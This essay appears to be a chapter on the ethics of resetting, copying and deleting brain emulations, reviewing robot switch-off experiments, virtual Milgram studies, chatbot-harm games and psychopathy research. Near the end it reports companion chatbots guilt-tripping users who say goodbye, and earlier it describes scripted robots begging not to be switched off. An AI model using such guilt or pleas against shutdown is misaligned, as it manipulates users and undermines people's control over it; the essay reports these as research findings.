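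A reset after a pleasant day has the opposite effect. Nothing bad happened during the day, so any harm lies in losing it. An owner who says that a reset "puts everything back as it was" may be roughly right about the em's memory but wrong about its suffering. Schwitzgebel and Garza write that someone who ran a world of simulated minds could "change the past by going back to a save point". It might look that way to the minds inside, but any suffering before the reset would still have happened.

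People would probably see that pain still matters to a digital mind that will be reset afterwards, because fear of pain seems not to depend much on how people think about their future selves. If someone told you that you would be tortured tonight and remember nothing tomorrow, you would probably still dread tonight. Tierney and colleagues told 132 people either that their identity would change radically or that it would stay much the same, then asked how anxious they would be about a root canal in a week or a year. People were more anxious about the earlier root canal, but what they had read about identity made no significant difference.

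The forum post then replaces John's body with a simulation of his brain, which is tortured for the same ten seconds over and over. A computer running at human speed could repeat the ten seconds 8,640 times a day. If every run counts, that makes 24 hours of agony a day, although the simulated John never remembers more than ten seconds of it. Bostrom rejects the view that exact repetitions add no further experience. Even on that view, an owner who resets an em and then hurts it in a slightly different way adds suffering, because the second experience is new.

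The remaining cases remove the computation step by step. First, somebody stores every moment of the simulation on disk and loads them back in order without calculating anything. (At one byte per synapse and a thousand steps a second, ten seconds would fill about 1.2 million terabytes.) Then they encrypt the recording and lose the key. Finally, they use an encryption method that makes the recording equivalent to random data. The writer is sure that loading random data harms nobody, but can't tell at which step the process stops being wrong.

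Several readers reply that the torture took place when a computer first calculated it, and that playing back the result adds little or nothing. Others take the puzzle as a reason to doubt that computation alone can produce experience. If the first group is right, a saved state from the middle of a torture session feels no pain while it is stored, and the pain would resume only if somebody ran it. Deleting the recording wouldn't reduce the suffering, and it would destroy the evidence.

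### The rested surgeon

Resets can also hide an em's workload from the em. Alexander's example in the Slate Star Codex review is a surgeon who performs five operations a day and doesn't need to remember anything from one day to the next. Its employer gives it one good night's sleep and saves it in the morning. When it begins to tire, the employer lets it finish its current operation, deletes it and loads the saved copy for the next patient, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again. The employer could also give it one beach holiday and save it at the end, so that every shift felt like its first after the holiday.

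With eight-hour shifts, the employer gets 1,095 shifts a year from one night's sleep. At any point in the year, the surgeon would truthfully say that it slept well and has been working since this morning.

The surgeon isn't overworked in the usual sense, because it never feels more tired than anyone does at the end of an ordinary day. If it is a different person on each shift, then 1,095 people have each worked for a day and had no evening. If it is the same person throughout, it has gone a year without an evening off and without getting any better at surgery. Either way, nobody remembers enough to complain. The surgeon may have agreed on the first morning, but if it thought it was agreeing to one day's work, the employer has used that agreement 1,095 times. To complain, it would need a record that a reset can't erase, such as a count of its shifts kept by somebody other than its employer.

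Resets could also stop a worker from changing its mind. Hanson's post *Shulman On Superorgs* quotes Shulman's proposal to prevent "ideological drift" by replacing each copy after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman also suggests saving ems regularly to find when each is most productive. An employer could reset a surgeon before it grew sick of its job and complained, and so start every shift with the same keen, rested worker.

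## Whether the feeling stops people from acting

People can think it wrong to erase an em and still do it, because their manager has told them to or because keeping it costs money. A questionnaire can't show how often this would happen, and researchers can't observe it directly because there are no ems. Instead, they have asked volunteers to switch off, shock or smash artificial characters, and counted how many refused.

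These experiments could understate or overstate how gently people would treat ems. Most of the volunteers probably didn't believe they were hurting anything. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated ChatGPT about as able to feel pleasure and pain as a rock. Someone who won't harm a machine they think feels nothing might be even less willing to harm an em they think can suffer. But each volunteer met one character for a few minutes, usually with researchers nearby, and in most of the experiments gained nothing by harming it. An em's owner might end copies every day and save money each time. The experiments can show whether signs of suffering are enough to stop people, but not what share of owners would spare an em.

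### Robots that plead

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), each volunteer sat next to an iCat, a robot whose face could look happy, surprised, angry or sad, and played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it for eight minutes. The volunteers had already read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the robot begged not to be switched off. Its speech slowed down as the volunteer turned the dial towards "off", and sped up again if the volunteer turned it back. Nobody urged the volunteers to go through with it, and they could have left the robot on, but all 38 in the final analysis switched it off.

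People were less obedient in a later experiment. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all of them students, planned a week's activities and played a question game with Nao, a humanoid robot. After about ten minutes, a voice from a loudspeaker said that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao then begged about half of them not to and said it was scared that it would stay dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent.

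Those volunteers had permission to switch Nao off, but nobody had told them to. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), the experimenter told 106 volunteers at the start to turn the robot off when they had finished working with it. At the end the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on.

It is odd that nobody spared the iCat. Its volunteers believed that they were erasing it forever, which for an em would be full deletion. Nobody suggested that Nao would lose anything by being off for a while, except Nao. If three people in ten had been inclined to spare the iCat, the chance that all 38 would switch it off is less than one in 700,000, so luck can't explain the difference. The robots looked different and pleaded in different words, and the volunteers came from different countries. The iCat's volunteers also knew from the start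 what they would have to do, but so did those of Őrsi and colleagues. Bartneck says in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. That may be true of hesitation, but these experiments give no sign that people refuse more often when the loss is greater. (The article also says that an observing scientist forced the iCat's volunteers to switch it off, which contradicts the original paper.)

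People's beliefs about minds may also matter. Őrsi and colleagues describe a study by Spatola in which people who thought of mind and body as separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. Someone who believes that a person's soul does not pass to their em might likewise be more likely to switch the em off.

### Uneasy, and still obedient

Many of the people who switched a robot off didn't do it at once. Both teams timed them.

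| The robot | Average time before people switched it off |
|---|---|
| iCat, clever and agreeable | 34.5 seconds |
| iCat, stupid but agreeable | 17.7 seconds |
| iCat, clever but disagreeable | 15.3 seconds |
| iCat, stupid and disagreeable | 11.8 seconds |
| Nao, businesslike, pleaded | 14.4 seconds |
| Nao, friendly, pleaded | 6.2 seconds |
| Nao, friendly, silent | 5.1 seconds |
| Nao, businesslike, silent | 4.3 seconds |

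The two sets of times aren't directly comparable. Bartneck and colleagues started the clock when the experimenter gave the instruction, so their times include the robot's begging. Horstmann and colleagues started it when Nao stopped speaking, and left out everyone who never tried to switch it off. The iCat groups were also very small, with 8 to 11 people each, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great caution.

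Even if the times are roughly right, hesitation did not stop people from switching off the iCat. Once they started turning its dial, they took less than two seconds on average to reach "off", although they could hear its voice slowing down and could have turned back.

People who felt distress didn't reliably spare the robot either. Horstmann and colleagues had the robot Nao either tell jokes and talk about its birthday or stick to the task. People liked the joking robot more, and those who liked it more were more stressed after deciding whether to switch it off. But they were no more likely to leave it on. In Őrsi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who felt more discomfort and tension at the robot's request were more likely to grant it.

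A virtual-reality experiment shows especially clearly that people can be distressed and carry on. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The volunteers didn't know that the shocks were fake and the stranger was acting. In one version, 65% of 40 people continued to the maximum 450 volts while the stranger screamed. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman. All 34 volunteers knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, and that they could leave at any time.

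Twenty-three of the volunteers could see and hear her. She complained more as the voltage rose, shouted that she wanted to stop, and slumped forward after the second-last shock. Seventeen gave all 20 shocks. Of the other six, three refused only the last one, when she had apparently passed out. The researchers left out one more volunteer, who had stopped after five shocks. Including that person would raise the share who refused from 26% to 29%.

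Six of the 23 stopped early, and another six said they had wanted to but went on. The participants' average heart rate rose from 70 to 78 beats a minute over the experiment. When the woman failed to answer the second-last question, they typically waited 23 seconds before marking her wrong, and eight of them read the question out again. Two admitted that they had stressed the right answers to help her.

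The remaining 11 volunteers saw her only briefly at the start, then received her answers as text, without any complaints from her. They typically waited seven seconds at the same question. All of them gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. All six people who stopped were in the larger group, but with groups this small, that would happen by chance about one time in thirteen. The evidence is stronger for the differences in waiting, stress and wanting to stop than for the difference in refusal.

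People have obeyed harsher orders as well. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which every volunteer gave a robot the maximum shock, though they showed compassion for it. In the comparable version of Milgram's study, 40% gave the maximum shock. In *To kill a mockingbird robot* (Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues, 2007), every volunteer smashed a small robot with a hammer when asked to. Most giggled or laughed while they did it, possibly to release tension. Oberlender and Erel note in *It was Tragic* (2025) that people who destroyed a clever robot in the 2007 study felt guilt and shame afterwards.

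### When sparing the machine costs money

In all these experiments, anyone who felt bad could stop without losing anything. But *Moral Concern for AI* reports a game in which 498 Americans could earn a small bonus in each of three rounds by harming the chatbot GPT-4o. The chatbot vividly described its suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they didn't. On average, they harmed it in 1.4 of the three rounds, so they gave up the bonus a little more than half the time. *Reluctance to Harm AI*, an earlier version of the same work, reports that 394 players harmed ChatGPT-4 in an average of 1.8 rounds out of three, giving up the bonus 40% of the time.

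Most of the players still doubted that an AI could suffer. Their hesitation is surprising, because hardly anyone would pay to spare an object they thought couldn't suffer. These results suggest that a written reply, without a face or voice, can be enough to make people hesitate even when they think the AI isn't conscious.

The game can't show how strong the reluctance was, because the bonus was small. Someone who turns down a few cents to avoid upsetting a chatbot might accept fifty dollars. Researchers could test this by offering players different amounts and comparing how many refuse each one. That would come closer to the choice facing an owner, who pays for the hardware each em runs on.

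An average of 1.4 rounds also doesn't show how the players differed. Nearly everyone might have harmed the chatbot once or twice, or just under half might have harmed it every time while the rest never did. The difference would matter for ems because in the first case most owners would sometimes hold back, while in the second some ems would be safe and others would have no protection. The players did differ to some extent, since women and older people harmed the chatbot less, and people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy harmed it more.

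### Other reasons to hold back

People may spare a robot for reasons other than worry about hurting it. Horstmann and colleagues think surprise explains much of the hesitation in their experiment. People waited longest when a robot that had been strictly businesslike suddenly begged for mercy, probably because they were trying to work out why. People keen on technology also waited longer when the robot pleaded, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next. An owner who had often heard ems beg would not be surprised or curious.

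Surprise does less to explain why some people refused outright. Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wanted to see whether it would keep talking, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. (Some gave more than one reason.) If many people had been afraid of breaking the robot, more should have left the silent one on too. And if surprise were the main cause of reluctance, the reluctance should fade with repetition, but players in the chatbot game became less willing to harm the chatbot in later rounds.

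Politeness to the experimenter probably kept people going when they would rather have stopped. Slater and colleagues say their volunteers may have continued to honour an agreement, or because they trusted a scientist who seemed calm, rather than out of obedience. *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality* describes an experiment of Milgram's in which two of his helpers pressed volunteers to raise the voltage. When the helpers weren't there, people tended to choose the lowest shocks they could. People may therefore be gentler when the choice is their own than most of these experiments suggest. An owner working alone would have that choice, but an employee who answers to a manager and has a mortgage to pay would be under more pressure than the volunteers were.

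According to the traditional explanation of Milgram's results, summarised in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication of the Milgram obedience study* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018), people under orders attend only to the authority and stop noticing the victim. This doesn't fit Slater's volunteers well, since several tried to help the woman they were shocking. Another possibility is that people side with whoever they identify with. Haslam, Reicher and Millard explored this in *Shock Treatment* (2015) by putting 14 actors through restaged versions of Milgram's study and then asking how far they had identified with the experimenter and with the learner. If identification matters, employees who believed in their firm's work might end ems quite willingly, without anyone supervising them.

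Players of the chatbot game may have been protecting themselves rather than the chatbot. Reading a long description of pain you have just caused is unpleasant, and players could avoid it by giving up a small sum. Someone who refuses for an em's sake would still want to know what happened to it after they left the room, but someone who refuses to avoid their own discomfort would be just as content if the harm went on where they couldn't hear it. Researchers could distinguish these motives by letting some players harm the chatbot without seeing its reply. If those players harmed it much more often, the reluctance would have been mostly about having to read the reply.

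An experiment with a robotic arm suggests that an owner could easily remove the unpleasantness. Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial arm leaned over and seemed to take an interest, and then to switch it off. All the students pressed the same switch on the same machine, but for half of them the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 described it in terms such as "dead" or "dying". For the others, the arm first folded itself up slowly, as though it were falling asleep, and only three of the 20 described what they saw negatively. If a firm gave its ems a peaceful closing animation, its staff might feel much better about ending them, even though the ems would lose just as much.

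### Ten thousand at once

Someone who ended an em the way people switched off the robot Nao would meet the em, hear it speak, and press the button themselves while it begged them not to. The owner of an em companion might be in that position, but a firm with ten thousand spurs checking invoices until five o'clock wouldn't be. Its staff might see only a number on a screen drop from 10,000 to zero.

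Distance made a difference even when the victim was human. Slater and colleagues recall that Milgram's volunteers were more likely to refuse when they were closer to the learner. The conditions ranged from one where he was out of sight and banged on the wall to one where they had to force his hand onto the shock machine. A spur that ends in a data centre is more distant than the learner behind the wall, because its owner would hear no protest unless somebody had built a way for spurs to complain.

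Slater's experiment can't show which part of closeness matters, because the volunteers who couldn't see the woman also received no complaints from her. But the chatbot game suggests that complaints can deter people even without a face or a voice. If so, the biggest difference between a laboratory and a data centre may be that no one in the data centre reads what the ems say. A firm could change that more easily than distance, by passing on spurs' last messages to its staff.

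Firms would also probably end spurs automatically. Somebody would write a rule that ends every spur at five, perhaps months before any of those spurs existed, and a scheduling program would carry it out every day. A volunteer who felt sorry for Nao could spare it by doing nothing, but a spur would end on time unless an employee stepped in. To save it, the employee would have to find the rule, change it, and explain the hardware bill to somebody the next morning. Many people who would never press the button might not do all that.

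The scheduler would also spread responsibility thinly. The programmer wrote a general rule, the manager approved a budget, and the operator only kept the machines running. Tontrup and Sprigman, who examine whether people use AI to offload responsibility in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, note that people often leave self-interested decisions to human agents for that purpose. A human owner could use an em manager in the same way. Slater and colleagues mention a related finding that the larger the crowd watching street violence, the less likely anyone is to step in. If a hundred employees all know about the five o'clock rule, each may assume that somebody else would have objected if it were wrong.

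Rank may also make refusal less likely. In Őrsi and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who worked as the robot's superior were quicker to reject its request, and those who granted it took longer to do so. Every owner or manager of an em is its superior.

Ending copies together would also reduce hesitation. If someone ended ten thousand ems one by one and hesitated over each for as long as people did over the clever and agreeable iCat, the hesitation alone would take 96 hours. If they ended all the ems with a single command and hesitated just as long over that, the delay would average about three thousandths of a second per em. Ending them one by one would also mean hearing ten thousand pleas. Players of the chatbot game became less willing to harm the chatbot as they went on, so a person doing this might well give up within hours.

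Finally, the money saved grows with the number of copies, but reluctance may not keep up. Let $c$ be what an owner saves by ending one copy, and let $m(n)$ be the smallest sum for which the owner would be willing to end $n$ copies. The owner ends them if

$$nc > m(n)$$

The number of copies can affect an owner's decision unless ending ten thousand feels ten thousand times as bad as ending one. Few people are ten thousand times as upset by a disaster that kills ten thousand as by a single death. Suppose that an owner saves \$1 on each copy ended, and that $m(n)$, the least the owner would accept to end $n$ copies, is \$50 times the square root of $n$. The owner would want \$50 to end one copy, so they would not end it to save \$1. Ending ten thousand copies would save \$10,000, and the owner would want only \$5,000, so they would end them all. In this example, the owner would end the copies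 if there were more than 2,500.

The square root is only an illustration. These experiments gave people one victim at a time, so they don't measure how quickly reluctance grows with the number of victims. It might sometimes grow faster than the square root. A command that ends ten thousand ems is a single event that can be dated and traced to a particular person. People who wouldn't be bothered by ending one spur might be horrified to learn that they had ended thousands of ems.

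### Chatbots that companies retire

Companies already retire chatbots that have many users, which is the nearest thing so far to ending many digital characters with one decision. There is little evidence that people object for the chatbot's sake. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined discussions in five Reddit communities about AI companions and deals mainly with what users feel they have lost. It also reports that users tend to think of the companion as separate from the technology that runs it. Someone who thinks this way could believe that a companion has survived a change of software, or that a company has destroyed it while the service is still running.

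Some chatbots also suggest that people can hurt them. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had the language model GPT play a human chatting with companion chatbots, then sent a prewritten goodbye and collected 1,200 replies. They identified several tactics, including implying that the user's leaving harms the chatbot emotionally. A chatbot can make this plea against ending a conversation whether or not it feels anything.

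People outside research have begun to discuss harm to chatbots. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics institute, takes statements by the AI company Anthropic and by Elon Musk to imply that chatbots can be harmed, or at least might be. The article treats this as a possible reason not to be cruel to a chatbot while it is running. Someone could share that concern without worrying that retiring a chatbot would harm it.

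## Sociopathy and different standards of harm

Many of the volunteers who switched off a robot or shocked a virtual woman were uncomfortable about it, even when they carried on. Some people, commonly called sociopaths, would feel almost nothing. Psychologists usually call this pattern psychopathy. Other people care about harm as much as anyone but wouldn't consider something like a reset harmful. An em could lose just as much to either kind of owner. But a good argument might persuade an owner who cares about harm, while a psychopath might understand it perfectly and reset the em anyway.

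### How common psychopathy is

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes low empathy, little guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Hervey Cleckley, who shaped the modern idea of psychopathy in the 1940s, stressed that psychopaths appear normal and need not be criminals.

Researchers generally regard the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which Robert Hare published in 1991, as the best measure of psychopathy. A rater interviews the person, checks official files, and scores 20 items. Totals run from 0 to 40, and 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy. Hare developed the checklist in prisons, and some items concern crime, such as juvenile delinquency, so a ruthless manager with a clean record will score lower than an equally ruthless burglar. Questionnaires, which ask people how far they agree with statements such as "Payback needs to be quick and nasty",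 are quicker but depend on honest answers from people who may lie habitually.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the measure used. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults, none of them from prisons or clinics. The overall estimate was 4.5%, but estimates for individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

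| Samples | Estimated share with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Measured with the PCL-R or a version of it | 1.2% |
| Measured in other ways | 5.4% |
| General community | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Staff of certain companies and organisations | 12.9% |
| Women | 2.9% |
| Men | 7.9% |

The figure for company staff may be the most relevant to ems, because firms would probably own more of them than individuals would. It is also one of the least reliable, since it comes from only three samples totalling 668 people.

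Most of the evidence that Sanz-García and colleagues review suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. If so, the number of psychopaths depends on where one draws the line. An owner who scores 28 on the checklist falls below the usual cutoff of 30, but his ems would be little better off than if he had reached it.

### Knowing that it is wrong

Psychopaths might treat ems badly because they fail to recognise harm, or because they recognise it and don't mind. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, argue that psychopaths recognise harm but don't mind it. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men without convictions. In one well-known dilemma of this kind, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, you can stop the trolley only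 by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance than with their own hands, and their answers didn't differ significantly between groups.

However, the study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. On 8 of the 11 dilemmas about physically harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to do the harm than the comparison groups were. Participants also answered the question "Would you do it?", which is about how someone would act, so their answers are an odd basis for a claim about what psychopaths know to be right.

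In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students a set of moral dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and you can divert the fumes into a room where a single patient is asleep. Students said whether diverting the fumes was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make such sacrifices, but no more likely to call them acceptable.

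This pattern fits the idea that psychopathic people share everyone else's standards but depart from them when they act. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the participants were ordinary students, 91 of them women. Tassy and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because the questions were about judgment in some and about action in others. They class the study by Cima and colleagues as one about judgment, but its question was about action, so their explanation doesn't fit that study.

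*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, so psychopathy accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true link may be weaker. "Unusual" judgment included a willingness to kill one person to save several, which many moral philosophers would defend.

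In a smaller analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at what people consider when they decide whether something is wrong. People higher in psychopathy gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26. But they also gave less weight to fairness, purity and authority, and the differences between these correlations were too small to show that psychopathy reduces concern for harm in particular.

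The claim that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care may be too simple. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment* (Luke, Neumann and Gawronski, 2021) used a method that separates three things ordinary trolley problems mix together: how much people respond to consequences, how much they respond to moral rules, and how much they prefer to do nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with this method, reports that people high in psychopathy respond less to both consequences and rules, and are more willing to act. On moral rules, they differ partly in their own standards and partly in their grasp of what society considers wrong. So some psychopathic owners might both care less about the deletion of an em and misjudge how other people would see it.

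Psychopaths also differ in ways that the overall label doesn't show. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, found no meaningful link between total scores on the psychopathy checklist and moral decisions, although separate parts of psychopathy were linked to them. A cold, charming owner who plans ahead and an impulsive one who breaks things in a temper could have the same score, but ems would need different protections from each.

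Trolley problems may also fail to test what matters most when an em begs, which is how its owner reacts to its distress. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply by reasoning alone, and don't isolate how someone judges causing a victim distress. An owner could reason correctly about trolleys and still be unmoved by an em's fear. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that they differed specifically on accidental harm, which the psychopaths judged more leniently. A psychopathic owner might therefore see little wrong if a careless backup routine erased an em's last file.

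A licensing exam for em owners would therefore probably let most psychopaths through. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* distinguishes knowing that others prohibit an act from appreciating why it matters morally, and warns that psychopaths who talk fluently about right and wrong may lack that appreciation. A candidate could explain exactly why torturing an em is wrong, get the licence and then torture one.

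Most psychopaths would have no particular wish to hurt ems, however, because low empathy only removes a reason to hold back. Sadism, the enjoyment of another's pain, is a different trait, though one person can have both. A callous owner might keep ems very contented if they worked faster that way.

### Who approves of uploading

Some writers on AI safety worry that callous people would be especially keen on uploading and would use it to gain power over everyone else. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this among 1,007 English speakers, who completed personality questionnaires and then read the story about the scientist who uploads himself and collapses.

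Before collecting any data, Laakasuo and colleagues predicted that people higher in psychopathy would be more likely to approve of the upload. The link was weak, and it disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people and calculate one's own advantage, which correlates with psychopathy at 0.53. Machiavellianism fitted the data better. They suggest that psychopaths are too impulsive to be drawn to a technology whose benefits come only in the long run, whereas Machiavellians plan ahead. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so a new study would have to confirm it.

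The simple correlations with approval were 0.18 for Machiavellianism and 0.15 for psychopathy. Machiavellianism alone accounts for only about 3% of the variation in approval. Sexual disgust (−0.32) and willingness to sacrifice one person for many (0.26) correlated more strongly with approval.

Approving of uploading is also different from being cruel to uploads. Participants rated statements such as "The scientist should be punished for what he did", and a tolerant person might disagree because the brain was the scientist's own. As in their earlier studies, the researchers didn't ask how the upload should be treated afterwards.

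The result may be more useful for predicting who would become an em. Suppose that only the most approving tenth of the population agreed to a scan. If approval and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 would put these volunteers about 0.3 standard deviations above average in Machiavellianism, so the typical volunteer would be more Machiavellian than about 62% of people. Hiring could reverse this small shift, because Hanson expects the most productive ems to be unusually agreeable and conscientious, traits that seem at odds with Machiavellianism.

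### One file in the wrong hands

One saved state can start any number of instances, so a few callous people could control a disproportionate number of ems. If a victim breaks down, whoever has the file can load it again.

Kind owners offer little protection against this once a file has spread. Suppose that $n$ people each hold a copy of Ana's saved state, and each has a probability $q$ of being a psychopath. The chance that at least one of them is a psychopath is

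$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With fifty holders, the chance that at least one is a psychopath is about 45% if 1.2% of people are psychopaths and about 90% if 4.5% are. Even if the other forty-nine treat their copies of Ana well, that doesn't protect the copies the fiftieth runs.

Anyone who stole the file would probably be a worse holder than someone picked at random. In North American prisons, 15.7% of male and 10.3% of female inmates count as psychopaths on the checklist, roughly ten times the rate it gives for the general public. People who steal minds might not resemble prisoners, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be gentler than the average citizen.

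Hanson predicts that most ems will fear mind theft as a route to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The crime would be unusually easy to overlook because, unlike kidnapping, it leaves nobody missing. If a thief copied an em named Ana, the original Ana would still go to work as usual. If he ran the copy at a thousand times human speed from Friday evening to Sunday evening, she would live through about five and a half years of whatever he did to her. He could then erase her, leaving no witness.

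Hanson thinks that ems would have many ways to guard against theft, and that mind-theft would inspire great moral outrage and charitable efforts. But people can only be outraged by thefts they know about, and the police would have to find every copy of the file to be sure of ending the crime. Hanson also argues that low em wages leave little profit in slavery. That might deter a thief who wants money, but it wouldn't deter a sadist who is willing to lose money.

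Hanson forecasts that some ems would let anyone copy and run them. They would not have to fear theft, because they would have given the file away. A trusting em might do this to be useful or to become famous, imagining thousands of friendly strangers, but a few of those strangers would almost certainly be psychopaths.

### If callous owners grow faster

Chance and theft determine how many ems callous owners start with. What happens later depends on whose businesses grow. Let $p$ be the share of all ems that callous owners hold at the start. In each period, let their holdings grow by $g$ times as much as everyone else's, so that if $g = 1.10$ and other owners double their ems, callous owners multiply theirs by 2.2. After $k$ periods, the callous owners' share is

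$$\frac{p\,g^k}{p\,g^k + 1 - p}$$

If they start as 1% of all ems and have an advantage of 10% per period, they make up about 54% after 50 periods. If they instead have a disadvantage of 5% per period, they make up about 0.08%.

| Starting share | Share after 50 periods if $g = 0.95$ | If $g = 1.00$ | If $g = 1.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08% | 1% | 54% |
| 4.5% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 85% |
| 12.9% | 1.1% | 12.9% | 95% |

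The starting shares come from the range of estimates for psychopathy. Knowing whether $g$ is above or below 1 would help us predict the long run much more than knowing exactly how many psychopaths there are.

These growth rates illustrate the effect rather than forecast it, and the result depends on whether mistreatment is profitable. Hanson expects the em economy to double in less than a month and the em era to last a year or two. If a period is three weeks, 50 periods take almost three years, which is longer than that era. After two years, callous owners who began with 1% and had the 10% advantage would hold about 22%.

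The formula also assumes that owners' characters stay the same. But a considerate owner who was losing business to a callous rival might adopt the rival's methods, regretfully at first. Harsh treatment could then spread faster than psychopathy. Conversely, a psychopath who was losing money because his ems worked badly might imitate his kinder competitors.

### Three people and one reset

People who feel plenty of concern can still disagree about what deserves it. Suppose Ana spends Tuesday answering letters of complaint, some of them vicious. At five o'clock her employer resets her to her state at nine that morning, as she had agreed. Three of her friends hear about it.

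Tom thinks harming people means making them suffer. The reset didn't hurt, and it spared Ana an evening of brooding over the letters, so he sees nothing wrong with it. Ruth thinks Ana has lost a day of her life. Although the day was bad, Ana had handled the worst letter with a patience she didn't know she had. Imran agrees with Tom that Ana is no worse off, but he objects because he thinks nobody should cut pieces out of a mind. He would also object to a surgeon signing his name on a patient's liver, even if the signature did no damage.

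| | Did the reset harm Ana? | Was it wrong? | What might change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | No | No | Evidence that ems suffer from being reset |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes, though less so because Ana agreed | A way for Ana to keep the memory |
| Imran | No | Yes | Very little about Ana's welfare |

All three may be fond of Ana, and none of them is mistaken about the facts. In a survey, one of them would say the reset harmed her, and two would say it was wrong.

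Psychologists disagree about how to explain someone like Imran. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray hold that moral judgment is fundamentally about harm, and that people condemn an act when they perceive someone damaging a victim who can suffer. On their account, Imran does perceive a harm, perhaps to Ana's dignity or to a society that gets used to editing minds, even if he struggles to name it. According to moral foundations theory, which Marshall and colleagues describe, people draw on separate concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Someone can think it wrong to throw away a Bible because it is disrespectful, even though it hurts nobody, and Imran's objection could be of that kind.

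One could test this by persuading Imran that the reset harms nobody and seeing whether he still objects, but he might say he was persuaded and still half-imagine a victim. The earlier finding that people who value purity condemn uploading more fits the theory of separate foundations well. So does Hanson's view that ordinary people object to ems as unnatural and worry less about the consequences. But people who find uploading unnatural may also suspect that it will harm someone.

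A long record of contented, regularly reset ems should reassure Imran if he is really worried about harm, but not if his concern is purity. In that case, he may be just as opposed to editing an em's memory to cure a phobia. Concern about purity can prevent both acts that don't hurt ems and acts that would help them.

Tom and Ruth disagree about how much the word "harm" covers, and its meaning can change over time. The psychologist Nick Haslam (not the Haslam who restaged Milgram's study) argues that psychology's concepts of harm have widened in recent decades to include new kinds of case and milder ones. Bullying, for example, once meant mainly repeated aggression among schoolchildren, but now also covers behavior between adults at work and milder acts such as leaving a colleague out. If the public's idea of harm keeps widening, more people will side with Ruth by the time anyone can reset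 an em.

Ems' idea of harm might narrow. Hanson thinks that as people get rich they feel less pressure to live by the stern values of farming societies, and that ems, being poor, would drift back towards those values. If people hold a wide idea of harm partly because they are rich, humans living comfortably off the em economy could become more concerned about resets while ems became less concerned.

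### When ems and humans disagree

Ending spurs would probably horrify many humans, while the ems in Hanson's forecast mostly accept it. Ems could also object to things that humans tolerate. A human who grew up with film piracy might see copying an em without permission as a minor offence against its owner, while ems might regard mind-theft as one of the worst crimes.

It seems natural to let the ems decide, since they are the ones being copied, terminated or rebooted. They know what it is like to wake up as a copy or to find a day missing, while humans can only guess. We usually let adults make such decisions for themselves. A man's neighbours have no right to stop him from boxing just because they find it distasteful. An em with a comfortable life might reasonably feel insulted if a human called that life an atrocity.

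But people can learn to accept bad treatment. A servant whose family has served the same house for generations may think it proper that he eats the leftovers, but his contentment doesn't make the arrangement fair. Philosophers call preferences like his adaptive, because they have adapted to what is available. The ems that existed would be the ones their owners found useful, and they would have grown used to whatever their work required. An outsider with no job to lose might see more clearly what was wrong with their treatment.

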